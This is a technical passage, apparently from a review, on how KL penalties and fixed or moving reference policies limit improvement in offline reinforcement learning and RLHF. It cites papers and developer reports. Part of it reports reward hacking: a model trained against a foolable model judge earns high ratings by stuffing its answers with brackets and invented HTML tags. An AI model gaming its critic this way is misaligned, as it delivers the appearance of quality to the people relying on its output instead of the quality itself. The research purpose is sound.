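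More steps helped when the recordings covered many actions and the demonstrator was poor. Recordings of random behaviour contain some evidence about almost every action, which keeps the critic's errors smaller. But random behaviour rarely achieves anything worthwhile, so a single step misses long plans, as in the A-B-C task. When the researchers mixed random recordings of the cheetah with recordings of a partly trained controller, a surprisingly small amount of the better data was enough for a single step to outperform multiple steps.

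### Moving the anchor to the latest policy

Other researchers have used repeated improvement successfully on the same benchmark. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) starts with a copy of the demonstrator and applies PPO's clipped update. When an update improves performance, the new policy becomes the reference for the next one. The permitted range for an action's probability is 1 ± 2ε times its probability under the reference policy, and ε shrinks by 4% at each of the first 200 training steps.

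With a typical starting value of ε = 0.25, an action's probability can grow by at most 50% in the first step. Even with ε shrinking, the probability could grow about 70,000-fold over 200 steps if every step raised it by the maximum allowed. In tests on two hopper datasets, the policy moved much less, and the ratio between its final probabilities and the demonstrator's stayed within the range allowed for a single step. When ε didn't shrink, the ratio could leave that range, and training sometimes collapsed.

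Return rose too. Over nine robot-locomotion datasets, the method averaged 83.4, compared with 61.7 for plain imitation, and in direct comparisons it beat a version that made only one improvement on the demonstrator. This seems to contradict Brandfonbrener and colleagues, but Zhuang and colleagues kept using the critic fitted to the demonstrator. When they re-estimated the critic for each new policy, results were clearly worse. Both papers therefore point to re-evaluation on old data as the harmful part of the loop. (The repeated version also had an advantage that the one-step version lacked, because it compared the performance of successive policies before moving the reference.)

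In *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023) refit the critic as well as move the anchor. They prove that on a finite problem with exact values, this loop ends at the best policy that uses only the demonstrator's actions, as other repeated soft steps do.

One test shows that a moving anchor can let a program earn a high return far from its demonstrator. The program had to cross a 7 × 7 grid from the bottom left to the top right, but its demonstrator moved down or left 80% of the time. With a fixed anchor, a strong penalty kept the program too close to this poor demonstrator. With a moving anchor, it found the best route at every penalty strength tested. The shortest route takes 12 moves up or right, each of which the demonstrator makes 10% of the time, so a policy that always follows one such route is 27.6 nats from the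 demonstrator.

With neural networks, the purely moving anchor performed poorly, even when training began from a copy of the demonstrator. Hu and colleagues suspect that each round's incomplete optimization lets the policy drift onto actions that aren't in the recordings, and that later rounds make this worse. They therefore used two penalties, one for leaving the latest policy and one for leaving the original demonstrator. The final score was lower with nearly all the weight on the demonstrator, and could be poor with nearly all of it on the latest policy. With intermediate weights, the method averaged 76.6 over 23 datasets, compared with 51.5 for TD3+BC, a standard method that uses only the fixed anchor. The best-performing version of the moving anchor still included a fixed one, which Hu and colleagues added to improve return.

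### Splitting one step into several

Choi and colleagues asked more directly whether an improvement works better as one large step or several small ones. Their method divides a total step size T equally among K policy networks, or actors. The first actor takes its step from the recorded actions, each later actor takes its step from the actor before it, and only the last one controls the robot. With K = 1, the method is TD3+BC, which maximizes the critic's score minus a penalty on the squared distance from the recorded actions.

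They first prove that two steps can reach places that no single step can. Let an action be a pair of numbers (x, y) with the score −(x² + 2y²)/2, which is highest at (0, 0), and let the demonstrator be at (1, 1). A step of size h minimizes

(x² + 2y²)/2 + [ (x − 1)² + (y − 1)² ] / (2h).

Setting the slopes to zero gives x = 1/(1 + h) and y = 1/(1 + 2h), so a step of size 1 goes to (1/2, 1/3). A second step of size 1 halves x and divides y by three again, which gives (1/4, 1/9). A single step reaches x = 1/4 only when h = 3, which makes y = 1/7, so no single step can reach (1/4, 1/9).

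This doesn't conflict with the earlier result that eight soft steps of size 1 equal one soft step of size 8. That result applies to a policy that assigns probabilities to actions, with a KL penalty and a fixed score for each action. Here the policy chooses a single action, and the slope of the score depends on that action.

With a fixed critic, the extra endpoints are never closer to the demonstrator than the endpoint of a single penalized step with the same score. A single step always ends at the nearest point with its score, since a nearer point with the same score would have a smaller penalty. In the example, the two-step endpoint is 1.163 units from the start, and a single step of about 3.34 gets the same score at a distance of 1.161.

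Choi and colleagues then trained chains of up to four actors on nine D4RL datasets with 18 budgets from 0.05 to 40, running each combination four times. They counted a combination of dataset and budget as low-return if its average score was under 20:

| Actors | Average score, T up to 1.5 | T above 1.5, up to 10 | T above 10, up to 40 | Low-return settings, T above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (TD3+BC) | 66.6 | 41.9 | 19.3 | 53.7% |
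| 2 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 24.9 | 41.7% |
| 3 | 68.7 | 71.2 | 33.2 | 35.2% |
| 4 | 69.1 | 79.9 | 41.4 | 25.0% |

Splitting the step made little difference for small budgets. For larger budgets, the four-actor version failed in 27 of the 108 settings, compared with 58 for TD3+BC.

Much of this advantage comes from the shorter first step. The critic learns only from the first actor's choices, and the later actors affect neither the critic nor the first actor. The first actor in a chain of four is therefore ordinary TD3+BC with a quarter of the budget. At T = 10, it takes a step of 2.5, while the single actor in the comparison takes a step of 10, and its critic learns from that actor's choices.

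The first actors' scores confirm this. For budgets between 1.5 and 10, they averaged 70.4, compared with 41.9 for TD3+BC at the full budget. The fourth actors averaged 79.6, so about three quarters of the gain over TD3+BC came before any re-centring. The remaining 9.1 points have a 95% interval from −5.4 to 23.6, so the later actors may not have helped. For budgets from 12 to 20, the fourth actors did no better than the first.

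A matched control tested the effect of re-centring alone. In both versions, four actors trained with the same step size and number of updates, at budgets of 4, 7 and 10. In the re-centring version, each later actor used the previous actor as its reference, while in the fixed-reference version all later actors used the first. Re-centring changed the return by −0.73 points on average, with a 95% interval from −10.6 to 8.1, but the effect varied widely between tasks. It raised the return by 24.9 points on the hopper with recordings of a partly trained controller and lowered it by 32.8 on the cheetah with expert recordings. In two closer examinations of that cheetah task, the second actor did badly at the larger budgets. The fixed-reference version then recovered, while re-centring lowered the return further.

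The comparison shows that re-centring has no reliable effect on return in these tasks. But the fixed reference in this control was the first actor, which was already one step away from the recordings, so the comparison gives little evidence about anchoring every actor to the demonstrator.

A chain works with a wider range of budgets, but that does not mean it is much better once an engineer has tuned the budget. Choi and colleagues chose the best budget for each method on two of the robots and tested it on the third. A chain of four actors averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8. The chain scored 17.1 higher on the hopper but 8.9 lower on the cheetah. Results were also mixed for actors that choose actions at random from a bell curve. On expert recordings of the hopper and the cheetah, a single actor of this kind kept a high return at a budget where longer chains collapsed.

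The researchers also measured how far the actors' choices were from the recorded actions. The first actor of a chain stayed closer than TD3+BC did at the same total budget, which may help explain why its critic caused fewer failures. But the last actor, which controls the robot, was typically 37% farther from the recorded actions than the first. This figure understates how far the policy moved, because variation in the demonstrator's own actions adds the same amount to both squared distances and so pulls their ratio toward one.

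## What happens when language models are trained this way?

The usual way to improve a language model beyond its human demonstrators is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first fine-tune a model on answers that people wrote, which gives them an imitator, π0. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. If it scores two answers R1 and R0, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(R0 − R1)), so a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of three points means 95%. Finally, PPO or a similar algorithm trains the model to maximize the average, over its answers y, of

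R(y) − β · log( π(y) / π0(y) ).

The average of the second term is β times the KL divergence from π0. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares this penalty to PPO's trust region, but the reference policy here stays fixed at π0.

The reward model learned from π0's answers, so its scores can keep rising while the policy's answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

### Is the penalty only a way of stopping early?

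In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward model. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. A KL penalty limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was not measurably better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping the run early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

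Even so, a penalty would have a practical advantage, because nobody has to work out when to stop.

Newer experiments suggest that how useful the penalty is depends on the critic. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models against three kinds of critic: a reward model, a rule that checks the final answer and its format, and a small language model acting as judge. The reward-model rows below give the share of answers that GPT-4.1-Nano, which had also supplied the preferences, rated above a standard answer. The other rows give accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

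| Critic and size of the trained model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
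| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the reward-model runs, the researchers stopped every method early, based on its win rate during training. The KL penalty still helped at all three model sizes, so it added something to early stopping. When the reward came from a rule that can recognize a correct answer, the penalty didn't help, and it lowered the smallest model's score by eight points. The larger model scored 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it when trained against a judge that could be fooled. Models trained without the penalty had learned to get high ratings from that judge by filling their answers with brackets and invented HTML tags.

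The method in the last column needs no reference policy. It penalizes how steeply the average score changes with the network's weights, on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks where a small change in the weights would lose the reward. It gave the best results in every row, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move from π0. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it could favour a broad region where the critic is wrong.

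### Four rounds of fresh feedback

If the reward model fails because its data are out of date, engineers could collect new comparisons and train it again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judges, selected one answer from each pair. They trained a new reward model, with only 70 million parameters in most runs, on these choices, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations eight times and checked progress on 2,000 unseen instructions.

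They compared three ways to start each round's policy training:

- from the original fine-tuned model
- from the policy that the previous round had produced
- from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final network weights

Restarting from the original model was the most robust approach. In round one, policies more than about 200 nats from the original scored below zero on the large reward model. By round four, the restarted policies scored above zero even at those distances, and the small reward model's scores were much closer to the large one's. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, instead of only the newest, also helped, especially for policies between 50 and 200 nats from the original.

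When training continued from the latest policy, the policies overoptimized early and again in round two, and they never recovered. The average score the large model gave them did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to shrinking variety in the policy's answers, which leaves later training little to learn from. Averaging the weights improved results steadily, particularly with a larger reward model, but it could not fix the worst runs.

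All of these runs used a KL penalty of 0.0001, which is too small to keep a policy close to its reference. A policy 200 nats away is penalized only 0.02 points, and if the reward model's scores span one point, the theoretical limit on the distance is 10,000 nats. The restarted policies stayed near the original because of the restarts and the fixed number of training steps. The comparison is therefore partly between amounts of training, since a policy that continues through four rounds has taken 24,000 steps and a restarted one only 6,000.

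Fresh feedback did not replace an anchor here. The continuing policies received new comparisons every round and still failed. New labels correct the reward model's scores for the answers that the policy currently writes, but if those answers are nearly all bad in the same way, the labels contain little information about what makes an answer good. Each round of optimization also changes the answers that the policy writes. In every round, the mismatch between the two models' score distributions shrank at first and then grew again as the policy moved far from the original.

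The experiment also tests feedback under favourable conditions, because the large model's judgments were right by definition. Human raters have consistent weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery, and each new reward model trained on more of their ratings would reproduce those weaknesses.

An anchor could make fresh feedback work better. For the loop to settle, a small change in the reward model must produce only a small change in the policy. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO doesn't ensure this. In a soft step from a fixed anchor, if retraining changes the difference between two answers' scores by 0.001, the odds between them change by a factor of exp(0.001/β). With β = 0.1 the odds change by about 1%, but with β = 0.0001 they change by a factor of about 22,000. The researchers did not test repeated feedback with a strong anchor, which would be the more informative experiment on how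 to keep the loop bounded.

### The case for moving the reference

A fixed reference also has a drawback when the critic is accurate. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, trained models to solve mathematics problems using a Python interpreter. Training took three rounds, each with its own set of problems, and the models attempted each problem 30 times. The researchers paired correct attempts with incorrect ones and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better attempt relative to a reference policy without training a reward model. One version kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference, and the other replaced it after each round with the latest model.

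| Gemma 7B model | Penalty weight | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed reference | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Updated reference | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Updated reference | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Updated reference | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

The updated reference did better at every weight. This may be partly because three rounds with an updated reference amount to one round with a third of the penalty, but the last row is evidence against that being the full explanation. Three exact steps with a weight of 0.5 have a cumulative size of 3/0.5 = 6, while the fixed reference with a weight of 0.1 allows 1/0.1 = 10, so the updated reference scored higher with, in theory, less total movement. The first round should be identical in both versions, and it scored 81.5% and 49.1% in the main run, so two more rounds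 against the fixed reference seem to have gained nothing.

The weakest penalty gave the largest gain in the first round but did less well in later rounds, because the model's attempts became too similar to provide useful comparisons. Xiong and colleagues expect a fixed reference to be more useful in ordinary conversation, where the critic is less accurate, and for preserving skills outside the training task.

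Ackermann and colleagues found a similar pattern in summarization, with a large reward model again standing in for people. Resetting the reference periodically raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for one model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for another, but made no difference to the strongest of the four models they tested. In theory, resets have the same ideal solution as a weaker fixed penalty, yet no weaker fixed penalty matched them in practice. On their broader instruction-following task, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference at one size and worse at two. (Resets also require many more training steps, which may account for some of the gain.)

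If the ideal solutions are the same, the advantage must come from how networks get there.

### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically what can go wrong during training. It measures a model's quality by its coverage, C, which is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability that the model gives a best-scoring answer. A lower C is better, because C is the average number of attempts needed to get such an answer. If the model gives one a sixth of the time on every prompt, C is 6.

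Before rescaling, a soft step changes the logarithm of an answer's probability in proportion to the answer's score. REINFORCE, a plain gradient training algorithm, changes it in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the average score. A common answer can therefore gain faster than a rare one, even if the rare one is better.

Take a made-up prompt for which the model gives the best answer (score 1) one time in six and a decent answer (score 0.9) half the time. The remaining third of the probability is spread over a thousand worthless answers (score 0). One gradient step with learning rate 1 and one soft step of size 1 give:

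| | Best answer | Decent answer | Worthless answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 0.617 |
| After a gradient step | 16.3% | 53.0% | 30.7% | 0.640 |
| After a soft step | 22.5% | 61.0% | 16.5% | 0.774 |

The gradient step improves the average score but makes the best answer rarer. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse when it is severe, and they construct an extreme case. The starting model has C of at most 6, but to get within ε of the best possible average, training must pass through policies whose C is exponential in 1/√ε. Ignoring constants, C reaches about 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and nearly 500 million for ε = 0.0025. The average score rises throughout, but the best answer becomes so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and learning stalls for exponentially many steps. By contrast, 25 answers drawn from the starting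 model would include a best one 99% of the time.

This happens even with exact gradients, and with a KL penalty of any strength toward the starting model. A penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect score is too weak to prevent the collapse. A strong penalty preserves coverage but keeps the policy well below the top score.

Resetting the reference avoids this dilemma. Each round has a strong penalty, so the policy stays near its current reference, where the gradient is still informative. The reference then moves to the new policy. If every round finds the exact soft step of size h, the policy after k rounds satisfies

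best average score − average score of πk ≤ log C / (h · k),

where C belongs to the starting model. The proof for a single prompt is short. Let p be the starting model's total probability of a best answer. As before, πk maximizes the average score minus 1/(h · k) times the KL divergence from the starting model. One competing policy gives only the best answers, in the starting model's proportions, and its divergence is log(1/p). Since πk must do at least as well after penalties, its average score is at most log(1/p)/(h · k) below the best. With C = 6 and h = 1, the loop comes within 0.01 of the best score after 180 rounds.

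Real training only approximates each step, and the main theorem covers this case too, with log 2C in place of log C. The policies also keep their coverage, meaning that for most prompts, every policy gives a best answer at least half as often as the starting model did. But the theorem requires very high accuracy. In the same example, it needs 249 rounds, each within about six billionths of a nat of the exact soft step. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round, and that the paper's complete guarantees apply to simplified models with fixed features and one-shot answers.

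The loop behaves like the proximal point method and goes all the way to the critic's optimum, so the theorem is good news for an engineer who trusts the critic but a warning for anyone trying to keep repeated improvement bounded. Coverage collapse is a reason to avoid a fixed reference only if the goal is a near-perfect score. An engineer who wants the policy to stop short of the optimum can use a strong fixed penalty, and coverage survives in that case.

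### What developers do with the reference

Developers' technical reports show no common practice. Some keep a penalty toward an earlier model, some reset it regularly, and some have dropped it.

DeepSeek adjusts the strength of the penalty to the task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on its open model of that name, says that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. Huang and colleagues say that DeepSeek's earlier training procedures, including the one for its reasoning model R1, combined a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference.

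Moonshot AI updates the reference when training its Kimi models. According to Huang and colleagues, the objective for Kimi K1.5 and K2 has no separate KL penalty. It trains the model so that the log ratio of each answer's new probability to its probability under the latest policy matches how far the answer's reward exceeds the average. This is another form of a soft step from the previous iterate. Ackermann and colleagues say Moonshot keeps this kind of regularization for training stability.

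NVIDIA's ProRL method and the closely related work in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keep the penalty but reset the reference model it is measured against. NVIDIA's researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. They found that a small penalty kept the model's answers varied and training stable, but over time the penalty came to dominate the objective and updates shrank. Whenever scores on a validation set levelled off or fell sharply, they replaced the reference with a recent version of the model and restarted the optimizer's internal state. One reset restored coding performance after a sharp decline.

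The way engineers estimate the penalty may partly explain how it could dominate with a weight of only 0.0001. For each sampled token, a common formula takes the ratio r of the reference's probability to the current model's and computes r − log r − 1. If the reference gives a token a 10% chance and the current model gives it one in a million, r is 100,000 and the weighted penalty for that token is about 10, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Such tokens are rare, but a batch of long answers contains millions of tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* identifies the same situation as a source of systematic error and corrects the estimator.

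As in Wolf and colleagues' runs, such a small weight would hardly limit the distance even if the reference never moved. NVIDIA's resets therefore affect how well training runs but hardly change the theoretical limit. Training started from a small model that DeepSeek had taught to imitate R1, which had already been through reinforcement learning, so even the first reference was not a human imitator.

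Other developers leave the penalty out. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, to let the model move further from its starting point. NVIDIA's researchers reply that the case for dropping it often concerns models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already reason coherently and so had more ability to lose. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports leaving the penalty out because the policy and a reference model did not both fit in memory on the project's two GPUs.

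The reference can also be the policy that generated the training data. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes this for agents whose tasks take minutes, so that their training data come from versions of the model that are several updates old. The system has to record that policy's probabilities anyway, so it needs no separate reference model. Such a penalty can matter even for raw performance. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when small models were trained from scratch with rare rewards, GRPO's error rose during training without the penalty toward the data-generating policy.

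Most of the reasons these reports give concern speed, stability, memory and final scores. NVIDIA also mentions protection against spurious rewards, but its recipe moves the reference model when progress stalls, and a fixed reference causes such stalls when it works. Knowing that training used "a KL penalty" therefore gives a reader little idea of how far the model could move. The reader also needs to know the penalty's weight, which model served as the reference, and how often the reference changed.

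### Does training go beyond the base model's range?

Reinforcement learning may only bring out what the starting model could already do, which would be reassuring. Researchers test this with pass@n, the share of problems a model solves at least once in n attempts. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the trained model should score higher at small n, and the original should catch up as n grows.

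Xiong and colleagues saw this pattern. Their trained models were better with few attempts, but beyond 16 attempts all the models performed about equally on both sets of problems. They conclude that training drew out knowledge from earlier stages without adding any. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a trained model lost more questions than it gained, which suggests that training can even shrink the range of questions a model can answer.

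Coverage collapse is one way that could happen, and Ackermann and colleagues observed a milder form of narrowing. They trained a model on competition mathematics with a rule-based reward and grouped the test questions by initial difficulty. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest group, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% over the same steps. With the gradient penalty, both groups ended higher, at 16.2% and 89.2%.

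NVIDIA's researchers, by contrast, argue that long training on varied tasks achieves more than short training on a single task. Their model improved on the starting model by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But these figures are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the starting model would have solved the same problems with a thousand tries.

The dispute depends partly on n, the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A test with 1,000 attempts would miss the solution 99.9% of the time, and researchers would probably conclude that the model can't solve the problem. If a correct answer scores 1 and all others 0, a cumulative step size of 10 raises the success rate to about 2%, and 1,000 attempts then almost always include a success. By the pass@n test, the model has gained a new ability, although the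 soft step only made an already possible answer more likely.

Such a step is hard to start, because training has to sample a success before it can reinforce one. In Xiong and colleagues' first round, the model solved 60% of the problems at least once in 6 attempts, 83% in 12 and 92.5% in 30. NVIDIA's procedure discards any problem on which all 16 or 32 attempts fail, because when every attempt gets the same score, there is no better answer to learn from. The model can improve on those problems only by practicing on others, which may make a successful attempt likely enough to appear. This kind of transfer could extend a model's range, and the formula for a single prompt does not account for it.

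The newest theoretical work does not settle whether training can do more than amplify existing behaviour. Huang and colleagues' guarantees cover only amplification, because they depend on C, which is infinite if the starting model never gives a best answer. They leave it to future research to find the conditions under which training can do more. The experiments are also too small to be strong evidence about the largest systems. Xiong and colleagues' models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's had 1.5 billion.

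Whether training gives a model new abilities matters much less for boundedness than one might expect. Ackermann and colleagues' model whose accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% didn't need a new ability to get worse. It could already write brackets and HTML tags, and the judge's scores made them common.
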